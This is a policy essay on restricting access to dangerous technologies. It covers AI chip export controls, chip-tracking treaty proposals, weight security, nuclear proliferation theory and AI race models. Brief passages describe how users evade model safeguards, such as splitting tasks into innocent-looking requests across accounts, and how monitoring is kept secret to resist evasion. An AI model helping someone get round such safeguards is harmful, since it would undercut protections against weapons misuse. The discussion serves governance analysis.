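A customer whom one DNA synthesis firm turns away can try another that doesn't screen orders. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem and tried to solve it by sharing their refusals. Benchtop synthesisers add another problem, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA places no order for a company to screen. Either the machine has to check the sequence or its maker has to check the buyer.

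### Chips and the machines that make them

The US chip controls target a great power, China, so the argument about unpredictable terrorists does not fully justify them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Department of Commerce, argues in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) that advanced chips could help China to modernise its armed forces, improve calculations for weapons design and carry out domestic surveillance. According to Anderljung and Hazell, the US government restricts who gets the chips because it probably cannot intervene once they are in use.

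The US Bureau of Industry and Security defines controlled chips by their technical performance. Exporters need a licence to send these chips, computers that contain them, or machines that make the chips to China and certain other destinations. Since October 2022 the rules have also limited what US citizens and companies may do to support advanced chip production in China. A separate "Entity List" names organisations that face extra restrictions. A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI models need, to the controls and gave exporters eight new warning signs of a suspicious sale. A month later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for the factories that make and package chips for other firms.

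Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would not apply to them. The United States therefore uses the foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods whose makers used American technology, software or tools. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese buyer, the sale may need an American licence, even though the chip never enters the United States. The rule applies only to specified combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to more chip-making machines, including some containing chips that nobody could produce without American technology.

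The rule reaches so far because chip production has several chokepoints, of which lithography is the best example. To make a chip, a machine shines light through or off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive layer on a silicon wafer, and the factory repeats this for layer after layer. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with very precise mirrors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it depends on specialised suppliers, some of them American.

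A country without the newest lithography machines can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times on older machines, but this is slower and produces more defective chips. Controls on lithography therefore mainly make advanced chips scarce and expensive, and only until someone builds an equivalent machine.

### Proposals for a non-proliferation regime for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes turning the chip controls into a treaty. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if an international agency had certified that they regulate frontier AI properly. A country that lost its certificate could regain it by complying. Belfield argues that this would be less hostile to China than the existing controls, because China would have a way to get the chips.

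Belfield's plan starts with a register of chips. Each chip would get a unique identity, and sellers would report every transfer, so that inspectors could trace a missing chip to its last registered holder. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar licensing system with more inspectors, who would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the records.

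Both proposals would also use the chips themselves to enforce the restrictions. A trusted computer could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Since light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. A chip that failed the test, or that did not receive regular permission to keep running, could shut itself down. Hendrycks and colleagues think updates to the software built into existing chips could achieve much of this, but they expect it only to reduce smuggling.

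The case for such a regime depends on how closely AI capabilities follow computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a frontier model takes perhaps only a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands to train it. Chip controls are thus much better at stopping a group from training a frontier model than from running one that it has stolen or downloaded.

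Belfield adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation soon falls behind the next. This makes restrictions more useful against a state that wants to keep up with the frontier than against a terrorist group that needs only a certain level of capability. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two to two and a half years, so the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by three quarters in four to five years, even without more efficient methods.

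Better methods would lower the cost further, and chip controls do little to stop people finding them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. Testing ideas at scale takes far more computing power. Scher concludes that a lasting halt would have to cover research as well as chips, and lists preventing the spread of algorithms and training data as a possible measure.

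### Limits on the models

Once a dangerous AI model exists, the first task is to keep its weights from being copied. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving access only to vetted employees who need it and protecting the weights with several layers of defence. They also want governments to share intelligence about hackers with AI companies. They aim to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, because they consider security against a superpower implausible. Such security could take years to achieve and might drive out foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. Even the lower standard may be hard to meet, since Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the think tank RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

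Securing a model's weights achieves nothing if the developer publishes them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

If the developer keeps the weights, it can offer tiered access, giving users more capabilities the more it knows about them. A new anonymous account would face the strictest safeguards, while a virologist who had proved her identity and her need could get answers that the model refuses to give others. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging users by a series of requests, because it is hard to infer someone's purpose from one odd request. They would also keep some details of the monitoring secret to make it harder to evade.

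The developer can also withhold a function from everyone. It can remove the relevant material from the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. Or it can leave the ability in the model and block its use by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, or adding "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing relates to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around such measures before one succeeded. Since attackers can automate their attempts, a developer still needs several layers of protection. Someone who steals the model's weights can also run it without the filters, but would have to train it in any skill it never learned.

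To keep developers improving these safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues favour compulsory government tests and a presumption that a developer is partly liable if someone uses its model to cause grave harm. They prefer these measures to licensing, because good practice in AI changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

### What makes a good target

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and talent that also go into AI. Large data centres are visible, the owner of a chip can keep others from using it, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and few firms make them. A published algorithm has none of these advantages. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

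A good target for control has few suppliers, is hard to replace and is easy to detect. Controlling it should also place little burden on legitimate users, since Anderljung and Hazell show that this burden can quickly outweigh the harm prevented. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Target | Few suppliers | Hard to replace | Easy to detect | Little civilian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
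| DNA synthesisers | No | Partly | No | No |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes, for training frontier models | Only in large numbers | Partly |
| Model weights | Yes, until release or theft | Depends on rival models | No | Depends on the model |

Fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, comes closest to meeting all the conditions for restricting access. No nuclear weapon works without it, and few states can produce it. Most power stations run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so governments can restrict fissile material without affecting them. Detection is the hardest condition to meet, because a state can enrich uranium in a hidden centrifuge plant.

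DNA synthesisers are poorly suited to a ban. They are small and found in ordinary laboratories, and a researcher without one can order DNA from a company. A ban would hurt medicine and biology far more than it would hurt attackers. Screening DNA orders is a better control because it refuses only the few that look dangerous, so nearly all medical and biological work can continue.

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. He also estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls can exempt phones, cars and household computers. But in a country that cannot buy the advanced chips, civilians lose access to them as well as the army. A centre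 with 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and is hard to hide, but a smuggler can carry a few chips in a suitcase.

Model weights look like a good target for restrictions only while one company holds the sole copy. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Guarding them is also pointless if a rival has published an equally capable model. How much legitimate users lose depends on what the company offers instead. Most people need only the model's answers, which they can get through the company's interface, but researchers who want to examine or adapt the model need the weights.

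## The case for changing what actors want

The ability to build nuclear weapons does not by itself lead states to build them. For states and nuclear weapons, this gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind export controls that plenty of buyers would misuse a technology if they could get it. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) cites an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build the bomb in a crash programme. Even if those thirty included all eight states that then had nuclear weapons or the parts for them, more than twenty could have built one and had not.

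The means to build weapons also spread, partly because governments help spread them. Sagan counted 57 states that were running or building nuclear reactors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promotes civilian nuclear power in exchange for inspections. He expected the lasting problem to be keeping a growing number of capable states content without nuclear weapons, although the few that were actively seeking them, such as Iraq and North Korea, got most of the attention.

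A state that restrains itself willingly also needs less policing. Inspectors who visit Norway confirm that it isn't building nuclear weapons, which Norway is happy for its neighbours to know. When a government wants the bomb, suppliers have to watch for its purchases at every port, and it will keep looking for goods they forgot to put on their export control lists, as Iraq did.

The number of capable states doesn't prove that only motive matters. A crash programme is expensive, and export controls may have raised the cost enough to deter a government that was only half interested. But that explanation also depends on the government's interest being weak, which makes it useful to know where that interest comes from.

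### Three reasons to want the bomb

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, sets out three explanations, which he calls the security, domestic politics and norms models.

The security model was close to a consensus when he wrote. It holds that no world government protects states from one another, so a state whose rival gets the bomb must build its own or find an ally that will threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, summed this up as "proliferation begets proliferation". On this account, the Soviet Union built the bomb in response to the United States, India in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India. The model also holds that states don't build the bomb if they face no serious threat or trust an ally's promise.

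If that is right, the United States should keep its nuclear guarantees to allies, including the option of using nuclear weapons first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helps because a state can forgo nuclear weapons more safely when it knows its neighbours are doing the same. Article VI, in which the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament, hardly matters, because keeping that promise would not make other states more secure.

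Sagan mainly objects to how scholars support this model. They often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to a threat they assume caused it, or they trust leaders who have good reason to say they acted in the national interest.

India fits the domestic politics model better. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, and American intelligence thought India could follow by 1967 or 1968. India didn't test one until 1974, and in the meantime its officials disagreed about whether to build it. Prime Minister Shastri thought a bomb too expensive. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one using a cost estimate that left out the reactors. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, halted the preparations, and the scientists who wanted a bomb won over Indira Gandhi only after Sarabhai died in 1971. The defence minister reportedly learned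 of the final decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister 48 hours before, which is hard to explain if the purpose was defence. Gandhi's public support, which had been at a record low, rose by a third within a month of the test. Sagan admits that nobody has firm evidence of her reasons.

In this model, pressure for the bomb comes from nuclear laboratories that want money and prestige, from parts of the armed forces, and from politicians who expect it to be popular. Outsiders can help the bomb's domestic opponents. Lenders could deduct the cost of a suspect programme from a country's loans, experts could publish honest estimates of costs and accident risks, and foreign governments could offer weapons scientists other research. Article VI matters in this model because advocates of a bomb can point to nuclear powers that refuse to give up theirs.

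According to the norms model, states also acquire weapons for what they symbolise, much as a poor country may run a national airline because modern states have one. Sagan's example is France, which began secret weapons research in December 1954 and set aside money for a prototype in May 1955. Both steps came before American and Soviet pressure forced France out of Suez in 1956, the usual explanation for its decision to build the bomb. Seven other European states, among them West Germany, Italy and Sweden, did not build a bomb, although they could have and had similar reasons to fear the Soviet Union. Sagan concludes that French leaders mainly wanted their country to count as a great power again.

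By the 1990s, nuclear weapons had come to symbolise something different. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and public support for keeping them rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Yet in November 1994 its parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. Sagan argues that the treaty made keeping the weapons look like joining Iraq and North Korea rather than France and China. The treaty also made it easier for Western governments to threaten economic penalties together, and for Ukrainians to accept American money without feeling that they were selling their weapons. Penalties and money evidently had a large influence on the outcome, so the case is better evidence that a norm can amplify material pressure than that it can replace it.

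Sagan suggests that the norm would be stronger if nuclear powers took disarmament seriously and states had other ways to gain prestige. For example, Japan, Germany and India could receive permanent seats on the UN Security Council on condition that they had no nuclear weapons.

These recommendations conflict in one respect. An American threat of nuclear first use reassures an ally that might otherwise build its own weapons, but it also shows every other government that great powers rely on nuclear weapons. Sagan thinks the United States will eventually have to choose between gradually ending its allies' reliance on the guarantee and accepting a weaker norm. Most of the domestic measures avoid this conflict, so they are easier to combine with either policy.

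Sagan accepts that the security model explains the most cases. Farago (2025) goes further in *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, arguing from several case studies that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. He warns the United States against relying only on norms or democratic institutions to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats. His argument still supports working on states' motives, but through promises of protection instead of stigma.

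### How a norm spreads

In a 1998 article, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe the life of a norm in three stages. First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. Once roughly a third of all states agree, by their estimate, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" follows, in which other governments join largely because their peers have. These governments want to look legitimate and to think well of themselves, even if nobody at home is asking for the change. In the last stage, the norm becomes part of laws, military manuals and professional training, until officials follow it out of habit. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines is one of their examples. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

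The one-third threshold is only a rule of thumb, and some states matter more than others. A landmine ban has less effect if the countries that make or lay most of the mines don't join. Sagan stresses that norms also spread by force. Religious and liberal campaigners argued against slavery, but it took the Union army and the British navy to turn their belief into an international rule.

Some norms become taboos, which people feel they must not even consider breaking. Richard Price argues in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) that gas became taboo partly by historical accident, since shells and bullets also kill horribly. Diplomats at The Hague in 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before any army had used them, so gas entered modern war already set apart as a weapon that civilised states did not use. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear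 of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, because it also held back against enemies that had none. She credits popular protest and diplomatic pressure with creating the taboo, at first against the wishes of American leaders.

If Price and Tannenwald are right, campaigners can try to get people to see a weapon as a separate and shameful category before its use has shown how horrific it is. That was easier with gas, which anyone can recognise, than it would be with software that helps choose targets.

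### Changing who decides

The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Sagan draws on, looks at the coalitions that keep a government in power. Banks, exporters and finance ministries need access to foreign markets and dislike costly state projects that frighten investors. A government that depends on them has reason to drop a nuclear programme, while one that depends on the armed forces and protected state industries has reason to keep it.

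Argentina and Brazil both had programmes in the 1970s that could have led to a bomb, and they jointly renounced them in 1990. In Sagan's view, the threats they faced had not fallen much. Argentina had even lost a war to a nuclear power, Britain, in 1982. But in both countries, civilian governments with liberalising supporters had replaced military ones.

South Africa dismantled all six of its nuclear bombs, and the timing again points to domestic politics. President de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, although he later said that the country had built them against a Soviet threat that had since disappeared. His government also burned the programme's records before telling the public that it had existed. Sagan takes this as a sign that the outgoing white government feared leaving the weapons to the African National Congress.

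Outsiders can encourage such changes by tying trade and loans to openness. Sagan advises modest expectations, though, because the main causes are domestic. A coalition that gives up a programme can also lose power.

A more unusual proposal is to keep people with dangerous personalities out of power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that a few people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits do disproportionate harm when they gain power, and cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They suggest developing tests of these traits that are hard to fake, using them to screen people for powerful positions, and strengthening the institutions that keep such people out. The idea addresses a real problem, because deterrence and shame work poorly on a leader who doesn't mind other people's deaths. But reliable tests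 do not exist, and the rulers who most need testing could refuse it or use it against their opponents.

### Making weapons less attractive

Evidence that a weapon works badly can also lower militarisation interest. Sagan notes that the norm against chemical weapons held at critical moments partly because commanders believed that other weapons worked better. By contrast, Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that many armed forces regard AI as a "game-changing" technology, and that talk of superhuman precision may make them less willing to accept limits, even if it is false. Honest reporting of military AI trials, including failures, could therefore help to restrain its use, although trials showing that a system works well would raise interest.

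Scientists can refuse to take part. In 1957, eighteen leading West German physicists declared that they would not help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and the project continued without him. Refusal works best where expertise is scarce and the person refusing is in charge, as Sarabhai was in India, though even there it lasted only until he died.

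States that have lost some of their interest in a weapon may still need an agreement, because few will give it up alone. Lamberth and Scharre, whose CNAS study weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, call that balance the desirability of arms control. Desirability depends partly on the fear of reprisal, which at first kept Hitler from bombing British cities. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference.

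An agreement must also be feasible, which in their account means meeting four conditions:

- The rule is clear. Complete bans have held better in war than rules that allow some uses.
- States can keep to it. In August 1940 German bombers missed their targets and hit central London by mistake, and restraint on bombing cities collapsed within weeks.
- Each side can check on the other, through inspections or its own intelligence services.
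- Few countries have to agree.

Desirability and feasibility can partly make up for one another. The Soviet-American treaties had complicated rules, but there were only two parties, and the treaties limited weapons in peacetime rather than their use in war.

AI does badly on several of these conditions. A ban on AI would be about as unclear as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century. Many countries can build military AI, and an inspector who approves a drone's software cannot stop its owner from updating it the next day. Lamberth and Scharre therefore propose limiting things that a rival can see. For example, states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those a soldier steers. Such a ban would be more feasible because it would be simple to check, but less desirable because armies would have to give up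 a weapon they already value.

### Too early or too late

Lamberth and Scharre also think states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces rely on it. States successfully banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed this way. But an early rule can fail to cover the way a weapon is later used. Before the First World War, states banned only gas released by projectiles, and the German army carried out its first large chlorine attack with canisters.

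Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, is more pessimistic about timing. When a technology is new, nobody knows its risks and benefits well, and a few countries hold most of the capacity to use it. Those countries want freedom to exploit it, while others want protection from its risks or a share of its benefits, so the two groups agree on declarations and guidelines at most. Agreement becomes easier as the technology spreads and people learn more about it. By then, however, industries, laws and habits have grown up around it, which Rabitz calls lock-in. Governments at that stage tend to make the existing declarations and guidelines binding without changing what they require.

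He illustrates the early problem with synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, for which international bodies have issued mostly non-binding guidance. He illustrates the late problem with nuclear power. States adopted two conventions within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but these covered notification and help after an accident, not how to prevent one. The 1994 nuclear safety convention mostly turned existing voluntary standards into law.

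Rabitz assumes that states would have agreed on stricter nuclear safety rules without lock-in. This is hard to show, because they may never have wanted foreign inspectors in their power stations. His two cases also don't concern weapons. The successful early bans may escape his argument because no country had yet gained much from blinding lasers or bombs on the seabed, so there were no winners to object. Rabitz expects AI and autonomous weapons to face the early problem, since AI research is concentrated in a few places and its risks are uncertain. On either account, the content of the soft rules matters a great deal, because governments may later make them law almost unchanged.

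### Caution norms among AI developers

The companies that build frontier AI see its dangers first and can act without a treaty, while governments wait for certainty. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the rising cost of training has left the most advanced models to a handful of rich companies, which should make it easier for them to agree.

The advantage of numbers may not last for any given model. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. If that is typical, a company that withholds a dangerous model delays its spread by only about a year. Letting companies write the first rules could also lead to weak law. Rabitz cites the view that nuclear safety law is weak because states modelled it on the nuclear industry's preferences.

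The third argument for caution norms is that without them, competition wears safety down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, express this as a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

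score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

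Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level that everyone has chosen. But the team also makes disaster more likely by d in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

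s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows results for other cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
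|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and reducing the number of teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

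Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Such teams can't react to a close rival or try to make up for their own weakness. When every team knows every capability, the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. At low µ and low enmity, though, it is safer for teams to know all the capabilities than only their own.

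This is a problem for a norm that developers should publish what their AI models can do, since rivals will read the results. But Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which only the teams can use information, and they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. In practice, a published test can also alert a regulator or warn customers.

The paper acknowledges that its model is heavily simplified. It assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, which suits a single decisive invention better than a market where companies release a new product every few months. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a more reliable system may sell better. It also treats teams' capabilities as independent, although real companies copy one another and hire one another's staff. The model covers only disasters that the winner causes by skimping on precautions,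 not misuse of the finished system by its customers.

Some of the assumptions make the race look safer than it may be. A team in the model counts a disaster as the loss of everything it values. A company might instead expect other people to bear most of the harm, and so accept more risk. The model also excludes enmity levels above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *AI race*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, adds that a race between governments could make a war between great powers more likely.

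The precise percentages therefore mean little, and the model is more useful for showing why good intentions may not be enough. At the equilibrium, a team that raises its safety alone loses some of its chance of winning to rivals that are no more careful than before. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium together. Each team would need some way to see how careful the others are, but the model lets teams learn only about capabilities, not precautions.

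## The case against relying on prevention

Critics have different reasons for thinking that governments shouldn't rely on prevention. Some think that a general-purpose technology will spread whatever governments do, so money does more good spent on defences. Others fear that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Others object that restrictions leave power with whoever already has it.

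### Technologies spread anyway

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They want policymakers to reject what they call non-proliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They instead recommend resilience, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm when they do.

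*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on prevention mainly because AI keeps getting cheaper. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. A government that wants to keep a given level of capability from dangerous users would have to police a few large companies at first, then universities and start-ups, and eventually private individuals.

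*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay by Kapoor and Narayanan from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons and encryption. Nuclear controls took decades of inspections and diplomacy, and at times military confrontation, but they were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The methods for building AI are public, and the essay estimates that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. Encryption is the essay's example of a failed restriction. The US government controlled exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history is good evidence that software is hard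 to contain, but weaker evidence that containment is unnecessary, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it.

Restrictions can also make failures worse. If most applications run on one or two approved models, a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone steals the model, a society that relied on secrecy has no second defence. An attacker can also get around safeguards inside a model by splitting a job into requests that each look innocent. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging a user by a series of requests, which helps, but not against someone who spreads the requests over several accounts or models.

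Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. They would counter fraudulent emails with spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, and hacking with tools that find software flaws before attackers do. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find such flaws on a scale no human could match. Narayanan and Kapoor report that defenders gained from these programs because of their deeper access to their own systems, and think AI may also help defenders, though not painlessly. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

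Although they seem to reject access restrictions, they support two against biological weapons: better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They argue that these measures work whether or not an attacker has used AI. They oppose restricting a general-purpose tool such as AI when governments could instead control the few specialised goods that an attacker also needs.

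Bernardi and colleagues agree that restrictions on AI weaken as it becomes cheaper, but present adaptation as a complement to them. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI capabilities that people already have, by avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. If terrorists might hack a power grid, for example, governments could agree to track and prosecute them, grid operators could use AI to find and fix flaws, and hospitals could keep backup generators. The paper compares this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. It cites an OECD estimate that about 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

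The simple model of misuse supports combining access restrictions with defence. In the example with 200 actors and 0.02 events a year, a restriction that halves the number of actors with access and a defence that halves attackers' success rate together reduce the rate to 0.005 events a year. If the restriction then fails, the rate rises only to 0.01.

Supporters of restrictions reply that defences may come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, conceding that the slow spread of AI through the economy gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt a new tool. They also concede that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, and that the US federal government has done little of the work so far. Critics should therefore compare restrictions with the defences that governments pay for, which are much weaker than the ones described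 in the essays.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a few extra months would help defenders. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually so that others have time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise accept that testing before release could help defenders. A few months is a long time for a company that can repair its software in weeks, but it hardly helps a government that needs years to stockpile vaccines or improve the ventilation of public buildings. Barnett and Scher are most pessimistic about defence against biological weapons.

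*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the premise, arguing that AI wouldn't be continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects arrived gradually at first. It nonetheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, though its reasoning is closer to the American military's than to theirs. It argues that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks, and must keep control of where the technology goes.

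### Restraint and the lead over rivals

A government can restrain its own armed forces but not its rival's. Both sides might be safer if both held back, but neither can easily check the other's software, so a side that keeps its word risks facing a better-armed enemy. Adopting AI too slowly also looks worse than adopting it too fast, because a country can learn from any accidents that haste causes but may lose a war if it falls behind.

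The US Department of War (2026), which the government called the Department of Defense until late 2025, adopted this reasoning in a strategy memorandum of 9 January. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and instructs commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The armed forces are to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that isn't set by statute, and suppliers' contracts must allow "any lawful use" of their AI. One of the strategy's first seven projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

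According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the department's research chief, Emil Michael, adds that the department has used too little AI in the past. Vice President JD Vance had already told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Defence technology firms also say that military strength prevents wars. In April 2026 the software company Palantir argued in a manifesto that deterrence will rest on AI as the atomic age ends, and that America's adversaries "will not pause" to debate whether to build AI weapons (Fortune, 2026). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has since called the company's work "a genuine and viable antiwar movement". According to Edison's *Palantir Made $2.3 Billion Last Quarter and Calls Itself Antiwar*, Karp reasons that superior forces make an aggressor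 expect greater losses, so it is less likely to attack. On this view, campaigners who persuade a democracy not to build better weapons make war more likely.

A single firm's refusal may also achieve little. When Google gave up Project Maven, a military AI contract, after its employees protested in 2018, Palantir took over the work. Palantir's technology chief similarly said that losing Anthropic's models had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but he works for another supplier, so his claim is not independent evidence.

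Palantir also earns more when governments buy more weapons. Edison puts Palantir's revenue from the US government at $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 96 per cent in a year. Palantir has an Army contract worth up to $10 billion, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, has one worth up to $20 billion, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Both figures are upper limits, not commitments to spend. Edison rightly observes that this financial interest doesn't make the argument about deterrence false, though it is a reason to examine the argument closely.

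A weapon deters a rival only if the rival believes it works. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that a nuclear test demonstrates a capability, whereas claims about military AI are hard to verify and have often concealed how much of the work humans were doing. A rival that underrates a country's AI will not be deterred, and one that overrates it may rush to build its own or strike before it falls further behind. China's leaders can also argue that a lead in strength keeps the peace, in which case both sides arm and neither gains the lead.

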